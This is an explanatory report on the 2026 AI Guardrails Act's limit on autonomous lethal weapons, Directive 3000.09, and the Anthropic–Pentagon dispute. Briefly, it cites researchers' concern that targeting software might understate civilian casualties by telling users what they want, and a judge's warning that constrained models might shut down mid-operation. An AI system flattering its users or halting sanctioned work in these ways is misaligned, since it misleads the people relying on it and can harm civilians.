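# The AI Guardrails Act's ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization

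## The bill, the directive and the dispute behind them

S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, is a short bill that would limit how the US Department of Defense may use artificial intelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced it alone on March 17, 2026. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Armed Services. The trade publication MeriTalk found no companion bill in the House of Representatives.

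The bill sets three limits on the department's use of AI. The department could not use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a legal basis specific to them. And it could not use AI to employ lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The rest of this report covers the weapons limit, which is the only one the Secretary of Defense could waive.

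S. 4113 still supports military use of AI. Under its opening clause, the armed forces should adopt AI "aggressively". Slotkin said she wanted to give the Pentagon "left and right limits", a soldiers' phrase for the edges of a field of fire.

On the day the bill was introduced, Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), described the weapons limit as a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". Those words are not in the bill. MeriTalk quoted them as the office's description, and a June news report, NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, used nearly the same words without attribution.

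Authorization sounds like a yes or no that a person gives before the weapon kills, whereas "appropriate levels" of judgment and supervision are a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide which level is appropriate. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone into a valley to destroy any enemy tank it finds there in the next two hours, and the drone picks out the tanks. The commander has certainly exercised judgment. Arguably the commander also authorized the attack on each tank by sending the drone, but arguably nobody did, because nobody looked at the tank before the drone fired. Slotkin's office didn't settle the question in its press release, which mentions humans authorizing "when and how" the weapons fire but not what they fire at.

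### Who selects the target

The bill does not define an autonomous weapon, so readers have to rely on the definition in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is the Pentagon's policy on such weapons and the origin of the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it on January 25, 2023. The reissue was its first major update, according to Paul Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive.

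Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator after somebody has activated it. Engaging a target means using force against it. The drone in the valley is an example. The 2012 definition used the phrase "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new one omits "human". But the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning appears unchanged.

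A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A familiar example is the "fire and forget" missile. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft, launches and turns away while the missile homes in by itself. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon can find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and time the shot, provided that an operator decides what to attack. A specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank or "any tank in this valley". So the commander's drone is autonomous even though the commander named the kind of target.

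An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is a warship gun that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down on its own while a sailor watches and can switch it off. The gun fires without waiting for approval because a large salvo arrives faster than the sailor could approve each shot. It counts as an autonomous weapon under the definition because it selects its own targets, but the directive exempts some defensive systems like it from the high-level approval that most autonomous weapons need.

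Public debate mostly uses different terms, based on a human's place in a "loop". A weapon with a human *in* the loop attacks nothing until a person has chosen or approved the target. A weapon with a human *on* the loop attacks by itself while a person monitors it and can call it off. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody chooses or approves targets, or monitors the weapon to call it off, once it is active. These terms roughly match semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons and the remaining autonomous ones. The match is inexact because a fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous when the pilot chose its target, even though the pilot may have no way to call it back.

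Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not use the loop phrases as its test, so a weapon with the human out of the loop does not automatically violate Pentagon policy. Such a weapon can go ahead, but normally only if three top officials approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

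### A directive and a statute

A directive is an instruction from the department's leadership to the people under it. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version, which cancelled the 2012 one, without a vote of Congress, and later leaders can replace hers the same way. Pentagon officials cannot rewrite a statute, which has to pass both houses of Congress and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

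Two events in 2026 suggest how easily a directive can change. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", which on their face include directives. Xiaodon Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on June 5 tasking the Pentagon with rewriting Directive 3000.09. S. 4113, by contrast, refers to the directive by its date, January 25, 2023.

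### The break with Anthropic

The bill followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, makes a model called Claude, which US defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August 27 ruling in one of the resulting lawsuits. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibition was purely contractual, since Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the military uses the model. The Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, while those terms were in force.

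That fall Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving personnel access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Hegseth's January 9 memorandum turned this demand into a rule for all vendors. He wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memorandum's general theme was speed. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. An "any lawful use" clause removes the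 vendor's own terms of use and leaves the law as the limit. A use that departs only from department policy might still be lawful.

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an account that the government has not disputed, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. That legal label is for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or subvert national security systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

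Anthropic answered two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine were vital and that even fully autonomous ones, which take humans "out of the loop entirely", might prove critical to national defense. But he objected that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that the guardrails such weapons need do not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted the offer. Amodei objected to domestic mass surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values, even where the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible.

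The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. But the Pentagon would not let a supplier's contract rule out either use. Hegseth put it more harshly on February 27, demanding "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accusing Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

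The accusation that Anthropic wanted a veto had some basis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. A military planner might understandably find that intolerable. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the two usage limits.

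Both sides said they did not want weapons that kill with no human involved, but they still could not agree on a contract. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) raised the possibility that they meant different things by "autonomous", which seems plausible. The drone in the valley involves a human, since a commander sent it, but it selects and engages its targets with no further human decision, which is close to what Amodei was refusing to power. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Fortune that the Pentagon's last offer contained "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

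At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

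The rupture coincided with the US and Israeli war against Iran, where AI was already in use. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, a commentary by a former Pentagon specialist in civilian protection, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning, target development and decision support among the uses. The military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The uses on Just Security's list help people decide what to strike, and none is a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. The war therefore made military AI politically urgent without providing a clear example of the weapons Slotkin proposed to restrict.

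At an Armed Services hearing shortly before the bill's introduction, Senator Elissa Slotkin pressed Trump administration nominees on the use of AI, according to her office. Neither her press release nor the bill mentions Anthropic, but two of the bill's three limits cover the same subjects as the company's two exceptions, and MeriTalk presented the bill as a follow-up to the dispute.

But the bill would settle the matter on different terms. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic wanted to constrain the department beyond what is in the law. A statute would put a constraint into the law, so the department could not use a promise of "any lawful use" to avoid it. The constraint would also be looser than Anthropic's. The company refused, for now, to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, while S. 4113 would allow AI in autonomous weapons that kill,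 with appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision.

### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and each designation went before a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck one down on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation. It did not rebut the evidence that the company cannot access a model once the military has deployed it.

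The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, by contrast, upheld the second designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to exclude a company that would not allow its products in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. In April the court had declined to suspend the designation, unwilling to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during "an active military conflict", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither ruling limits the weapons themselves.

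On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled by November 20, when Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. In the meantime, the second designation remains in effect and keeps Anthropic out of military contracts.

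## What the ban says and which weapons it covers

S. 4113 limits autonomous weapons in two sentences. In the official US Senate text, subsection (b) lists uses of artificial intelligence that the Department of Defense must avoid. Item (3) is "the employment of lethal force" by autonomous weapons when people do not exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". A second sentence requires "all other uses of artificial intelligence in autonomous weapon systems" to be consistent with the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

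The first sentence contains the ban, which applies only if five conditions are all met: the Department of Defense is the user, it is using AI, it is employing the weapon rather than developing or buying it, the force is lethal, and the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon doesn't necessarily have to give up a covered weapon, but the weapon has to meet the human-judgment standard.

### Whom the ban binds, and at what stage

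The Department of Defense includes the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, the combatant commands that run operations, and agencies such as the National Security Agency. It does not include the Department of Homeland Security, any police force, or the CIA, which has carried out drone strikes. S. 4113 would not stop the CIA from using AI in an autonomous weapon without human judgment, although other law might. The bill would not bind weapons makers either, but they would have little reason to build a weapon their main customer could not fire.

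"Employment" is the military's word for using a weapon in operations. The Department of Defense directive lists design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and employment as separate activities, where fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. If the bill uses the word the same way, the Pentagon could design, buy, test and field an autonomous weapon that leaves no room for human judgment, and would violate the first sentence only when it used the weapon to apply lethal force.

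Senator Elissa Slotkin seems to have wanted more than that. Her office's one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), calls for safeguards on the development, testing and fielding of AI and for continuous monitoring after deployment. If (b)(3) restricts those earlier stages, it must do so through its second sentence.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

S. 4113 uses the definition of AI from a 2020 statute, now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter. A system is AI if it is "machine-based" and, given objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, such systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to generate options for information or action.

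This definition of AI is broader than machine learning, the technique behind chatbots and modern image recognition. The same statute defines machine learning as one application of AI, in which a system learns from data "without being explicitly programmed", so at least some explicitly programmed software should count as AI too.

It is less clear whether the definition covers older automated weapons such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the Navy first installed on a ship in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles and fast aircraft, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Its computer's decision to fire influences a real environment, so it easily fits the first part of the definition. It also perceives that environment by radar. But a lawyer could argue either way about whether a computed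 flight path is a "model", and whether applying a fixed rule about which flight paths are threatening is an inference from that model.

Specialists tend to use the term "AI" broadly. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, called the software in weapons like Phalanx "good old-fashioned AI" in an interview with Schneider (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) counts the Patriot and Aegis air defenses of the 1980s among earlier forms of military AI because they contained expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by experts. None of these analysts was interpreting the statute, but the Pentagon would have some trouble arguing that its automatic air defenses contain no AI.

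Some weapons are surely too simple to count as AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that an autonomous weapon need not use AI and that people sometimes classify landmines as autonomous weapons. A mine that explodes when somebody steps on it makes no predictions and builds no model. Neither sentence of (b)(3) would cover such a weapon, since both concern uses of AI. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't mention AI, although the directive excludes mines by name. The bill is therefore narrower here than the directive it borrows from. The gap is probably small for new weapons, because recognizing a vehicle in a camera image generally takes machine learning. For old weapons, the gap gives the department a reason to describe the technology as "automation" instead of "AI".

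The bill also does not specify what the AI must do for the ban to apply. A drone might use AI to fly around obstacles but pick its targets by a fixed rule, such as attacking anything that emits a certain radar signal. The department would still arguably be using AI in the employment of lethal force by an autonomous weapon, even though the AI had no part in choosing the target. If courts took that view, few modern weapons would be exempt on the ground that their targeting software doesn't use AI.

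### Whether shooting down a drone is lethal

The bill doesn't define "lethal force". Destroying a tank with its crew inside would clearly count, but it is less clear whether destroying an unmanned drone would, since no one is aboard.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's office said the ban covers firing autonomous weapons "to kill", which suggests that force is lethal when it is aimed at people or likely to kill them. On that reading, shooting down a drone over the open sea is not lethal force. But "lethal" can also describe the kind of force, whatever it hits, in which case firing a cannon shell at the drone would be lethal force and jamming its signal would not.

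The directive's wording favors the second meaning. It distinguishes lethal from non-lethal force, separately distinguishes kinetic force (bullets and explosions) from non-kinetic force (jamming, for example), and treats the type of target as a third matter. One of its exemptions from senior review covers autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" (materiel is military equipment). If force against equipment could never be lethal, "non-lethal" would be redundant there. This is decent evidence of how the Pentagon uses "lethal", and the bill's drafters had the directive in front of them. It's weaker evidence of how a senator voting on the bill would understand the word.

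Even on the narrower reading, a court might call Phalanx's fire at an empty drone lethal if the gun were used over a city. Phalanx fires thousands of rounds a minute, and the ones that miss could easily kill people when they come down.

### Borrowing the directive's definition

Slotkin's bill, S. 4113, doesn't define "autonomous weapon system", which looks like an oversight. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, as published by the U.S. Congress, uses the same statutory definition of AI but adds a definition of autonomous weapons that matches the directive's nearly word for word. Slotkin's bill does cite the directive in the sentence after it uses the term, which supports borrowing the directive's definition. The alternative is to guess from ordinary usage, which offers little guidance. Horowitz complained to Schneider that when Anthropic used the phrase "fully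 autonomous weapons", nobody knew what it meant.

Because the Act borrows the directive's definition, its ban covers operator-supervised weapons, including a gun that a sailor can switch off at any moment, but not semi-autonomous weapons, however much AI they contain.

It's less clear whether S. 4113 adopts anything else from the directive. The directive excludes mines and cyber capabilities in its opening section on scope, not in its definition of an autonomous weapon. A Navy sea mine that used AI to recognize enemy ships by their sound and attacked them without human authorization would fit that definition. The ban would cover the mine if the bill adopts only the definition, but not if it also adopts the directive's scope.

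### The rule for all other uses

The second sentence of (b)(3) applies to "all other uses" of AI in autonomous weapons. Because the sentence before it deals with the employment of lethal force, "all other uses" read literally means every use except that one. The statute would then require lethal employment to meet the human-judgment standard but no other part of the directive.

The literal reading would regulate jamming more strictly than killing, and it's hard to believe that anyone meant to do that. The directive tells combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways that fit their design, testing, certification and operator training. Suppose one commander sends an AI-guided drone to hunt tanks in conditions nobody tested it for, and another does the same with an AI-controlled jammer that picks out enemy radios by itself. On the literal reading, the second commander violates the statute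 because jamming is one of the "other uses", while the first violates only Pentagon policy, provided there was enough human judgment and supervision.

A better reading is that the first sentence covers only lethal force used without appropriate judgment and supervision. Lethal force used with them can then be one of the other uses, which must be consistent with the directive. This reading fits the grammar about as well and puts both commanders under the same rule, though a few extra words in the bill would have removed the doubt.

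The second sentence of (b)(3) probably also covers the development and fielding of AI-guided weapons. The bill's waiver clause requires notices to Congress about waivers "for formal development" and "for fielding". Those waivers would be unnecessary unless (b)(3) restricted development and fielding, and its first sentence restricts only employment. Developing an AI-guided weapon can also be called a "use" of AI in ordinary speech, just as a carmaker that builds engine blocks out of aluminum uses aluminum in its engines, though a narrow reader could say that building something is not using it. If the second sentence does cover these earlier stages, the senior review that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons would become a legal duty as well as a policy.

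The second sentence also makes the dispute about lethality less important. If shooting down a drone is not lethal force, the ban doesn't apply, but the gun's use of AI is then one of the "other uses" and must be consistent with the directive. Neither sentence covers a weapon that contains no AI or is only semi-autonomous. The directive also regulates semi-autonomous weapons, but S. 4113 would not give that part legal force.

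### Five systems

Phalanx, a ship's gun that defends against missiles, is an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition once an operator has switched on its automatic mode. An anti-ship missile has nobody aboard, so whether the ban covers the gun depends on the meaning of "lethal" and on whether 1980s-style software is AI. The Navy also built Phalanx to engage aircraft, which may have crews, so the ban could apply when the gun fires at an aircraft even if it doesn't apply when the gun fires at a missile.

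The AMRAAM is an American fire-and-forget air-to-air missile. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), it flies to a predetermined volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the target there and calculates how to intercept it. The article concludes that whether there is a human in the loop depends on where one draws the loop, because the pilot decided to attack that particular aircraft but doesn't control the interception.

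The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous missiles by whether the pilot chose the target. A missile like the AMRAAM is semi-autonomous if the tactics and procedures for firing it maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on. The ban therefore doesn't cover it, even if nobody supervises the missile after launch. But if a pilot fired an AMRAAM into a patch of sky to hit whatever it found, that shot would seem to count as autonomous.

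**A loitering munition looking for a type of vehicle.** A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack and then crashes into it. In Horowitz's example, a drone hunting Russian tanks flies to an area and runs each camera image through a classifier, software trained to recognize one kind of object. The drone attacks if the classifier identifies a Russian tank, and otherwise it checks the next image. An attack like this by the US military meets every condition of the ban because the classifier is AI, the tank has a crew, and "Russian tanks" is a type of target rather than a specific group that an operator has selected.

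Real loitering munitions are harder to classify because people can operate them in different ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has found a possible target, an operator still decides whether it attacks. Used that way, the drone works like a semi-autonomous weapon. It may still count as autonomous, since the directive's definition depends on what a weapon "can" do, and the directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for the purpose of senior review. The classification probably makes little practical difference here, because a person who approves each target supplies at least some of the judgment that the ban requires.

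Some weapons outside the United States need no such approval. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy radars on its own since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. The ban covers this kind of weapon most clearly, but it would not apply to either country's forces. Just Security found no reports that the US military deploys offensive autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has not said outright that it doesn't.

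The same article raises a case that will be difficult whatever the bill says. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier. The attack starts out as semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether an operator has still selected the targets, in which case the ban doesn't apply, or whether the attack has become autonomous on the way.

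**A counter-drone gun.** The current version of Phalanx, Block 1B, adds a camera-based sensor that lets it shoot at drones, helicopters and small boats. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy has also adapted the gun to defend against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds on land. The lethality problem is the same for a drone as for a missile. The gun also may not engage drones automatically. The Navy's fact file describes automatic engagement of missiles and fast aircraft but doesn't specify it for drones. If a sailor has to pick out the drone on a screen first, the gun is working semi-autonomously.

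**Software that proposes targets.** Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting. It combines satellite images, sensor reports and other intelligence, and helps staff find targets and match them with weapons. A person approves the strike, and usually another unit carries it out. Maven is not a weapon, although it fits the statutory definition of AI better than any of the weapons do because its purpose is to make recommendations.

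The table assumes that US forces are using each system in an operation, so that the first and third conditions are met.

| System and use | AI? | Lethal force? | Autonomous weapon? | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, firing at a missile | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, firing at a crewed aircraft | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably |
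| AMRAAM fired at an aircraft that the pilot selected | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Altius hunting for a type of tank and attacking without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altius attacking only after an operator approves the target | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Phalanx Block 1B firing at a drone | Probably | Unclear | Depends on who picks the drone | Unclear |
| Maven proposing targets for a person to approve | Yes | Yes, if a strike follows | No | Probably not |

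### Why target-recommendation software probably escapes

Both sentences of (b)(3) are about autonomous weapon systems. When Maven proposes a target, an officer approves it and an aircraft drops a guided bomb on it, the department has used AI in the process of employing lethal force, but it has not used an autonomous weapon. The directive makes a similar distinction. It does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and it treats even a weapon whose own software finds possible targets as only semi-autonomous if an operator decides what to attack.

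Outside analysts read the texts similarly. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compared Slotkin's bill with several other Senate proposals and concluded that their prohibitions don't cover software used to develop targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the directive itself doesn't cover software that recommends targets.

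The exemption would no longer apply if a person stopped making the decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that systems of this type can automate some of the steps after a decision, such as writing target assignments or execution orders and sending them to units. The exemption still applies as long as a person has made the decision. But if software chose a target and sent it directly to a missile launcher that fired without anyone's approval, the software and launcher would together select and engage targets, so it would make sense to call the combination an autonomous weapon even if neither part is one on its own.

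The legal boundary therefore depends on a person's approval, and critics doubt that the approval is worth much. Maven has sped up targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. According to Just Security's comparison of the bills, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. Many officers can work in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, but there can't have been time for leisurely review.

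The software can also be wrong. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped to 30% in snow. It has presumably improved since then. People who work with such a system all day may stop checking it, a tendency called automation bias. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender system, whose operators reportedly often treated its recommendations as if a human had made the decision.

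Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the whole distinction rests on a mistake. They argue that software which only informs a decision still shapes it before a person is involved, by determining which targets appear on the list, in what order and with what estimate of civilian harm. Policymakers have paid little attention to these systems, they say, because they assume the software leaves human judgment intact. Even with a person formally in control, an enemy might, for example, feed the system false sensor data, or the system might underestimate civilian casualties because it has learned to give users the answers they want. Researchers have seen the technical failures in experiments with advanced models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways don't claim that these failures have happened in a military operation.

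Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) questions the assumption that decision-support systems are benign because they only assist. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that commanders may come to substitute a statistical output for the legal assessment that the laws of war require. Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) makes a related objection to Anthropic, whose refusal to power fully autonomous weapons seems to imply that a human authorizing the strike is the main safeguard. The objection applies equally to Slotkin's bill.

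Defenders of the boundary point out that a person still decides when the military uses decision-support software, as the military said of its AI-assisted campaign in Iran. Blanchard and Bruun, who don't take sides on whether to regulate this software together with autonomous weapons, explain why this could matter. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank may destroy the bus at once. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, the bus is safe unless a person acts on the error. That leaves at least one more chance to catch it, although Blanchard and Bruun add that automation bias can turn the person into a passive approver.

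Horowitz offered a different defense. He told Schneider that humans stay involved in decisions about force because of the laws of war and the Pentagon's own rules on using force, not because of the directive. Those rules require commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whether they are using Maven or a bow and arrow. The directive is mainly about how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, so it would be an odd place to regulate a commander's dashboard. But Horowitz was more worried about senior leaders trusting such tools too much than about autonomous weapons, because operators in the field have training and standard procedures that don't necessarily apply to those leaders. He oversaw the directive's revision, so his remark is rather damaging to S. 4113, whose only ban on lethal AI outside nuclear weapons covers autonomous weapons.

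Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee proposed something similar in June, and Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that such systems need legislative oversight "at a minimum", but that the controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily. He said the hard part would be loosening them as the technology improved. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which asks the two armed services committees for meaningful human oversight of "any AI-enabled system involved in the use of lethal force".

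"Involved in" could cover many uses of AI. An analyst might use AI to sort satellite images and then check every result by eye, which seems hardly riskier than doing the work without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using similar software to keep artillery units supplied with ammunition, which is arguably also involved in the use of lethal force. A workable rule would have to single out the software that nominates targets or recommends strikes.

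Adding such software to (b)(3) would not satisfy the critics either. A person already approves the targets that Maven proposes, and the Pentagon could point to that approval as its "appropriate" level of human judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks that operators have enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment before approving a target. S. 4113 doesn't mention time or information, even for the weapons it covers.

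## How Directive 3000.09 controls autonomous weapons

S. 4113 would require most uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09, so the bill's practical effect depends heavily on what the directive already requires. The directive does not ban any category of weapon. Horowitz told reporters on the day the 2023 version came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that news reports often get this wrong.

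The directive sets out a procedure, with conditions for designing, testing, approving and using a weapon. Suppose an Army office wants to develop the tank-hunting drone from the valley example.

### What falls outside the directive

The office must first check whether the Department of Defense directive covers the drone. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

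The directive gives no reasons for these exclusions. Some are easy to explain, since an unguided shell can't select a target and a soldier who steers a missile by wire chooses its target throughout the flight. The exclusions for cyber capabilities and mines are harder to explain this way, because malware or a modern sea mine could select its own target. Excluded weapons are also subject to none of the directive's requirements, whereas exempt weapons skip the review by senior officials but must still meet the design and testing rules.

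The directive does not cover an unarmed surveillance drone, but it applies once the drone is armed. Human Rights Watch suggests that the 2023 rules on modified systems may address an old complaint that the first armed drones were not properly reviewed because they entered service without weapons.

The Army's drone is armed and picks its own targets, so the directive applies.

### Design and testing

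Every weapon the directive covers, autonomous or semi-autonomous, must meet its design rules. The central rule is the human-judgment standard, which the directive does not define. Most of the other rules are more concrete.

The drone has to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it has to break off or get more input from an operator before it continues. In the valley, it would have to stop attacking after two hours, and it could not chase a fleeing tank over the ridge. The enemy may well have jammed the drone's radio by then, so the drone needs to be able to break off by itself. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum period or area, so a commander who intended a month-long hunt across a whole province could arguably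 comply.

The drone's controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator performs and which the drone performs. They must also show the drone's status and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Because the drone uses AI, it must be consistent with the AI ethical principles the department adopted in 2020. One of these calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

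The directive also requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit and understand the technology. Scharre connects this rule to the rise of deep learning, a kind of machine learning that often lacks transparency. An engineer might know that the drone had mistaken a tractor for a tank but be unable to say why.

Testers then have to confirm that the drone works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. Tank crews could throw netting over their vehicles, park next to barns or set out inflatable decoys, so the drone has to do more than recognize tanks in an open field. Testers also have to look for unanticipated behavior, attack the software as a hacker would, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone with new data. These requirements apply however the Army buys the drone. Scharre welcomes that clause because the department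 has many ways to buy weapons, some with little oversight from the Secretary's staff.

The directive sets no pass mark for these tests. They must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended and that its designers have minimized the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but the directive doesn't specify those levels. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help.

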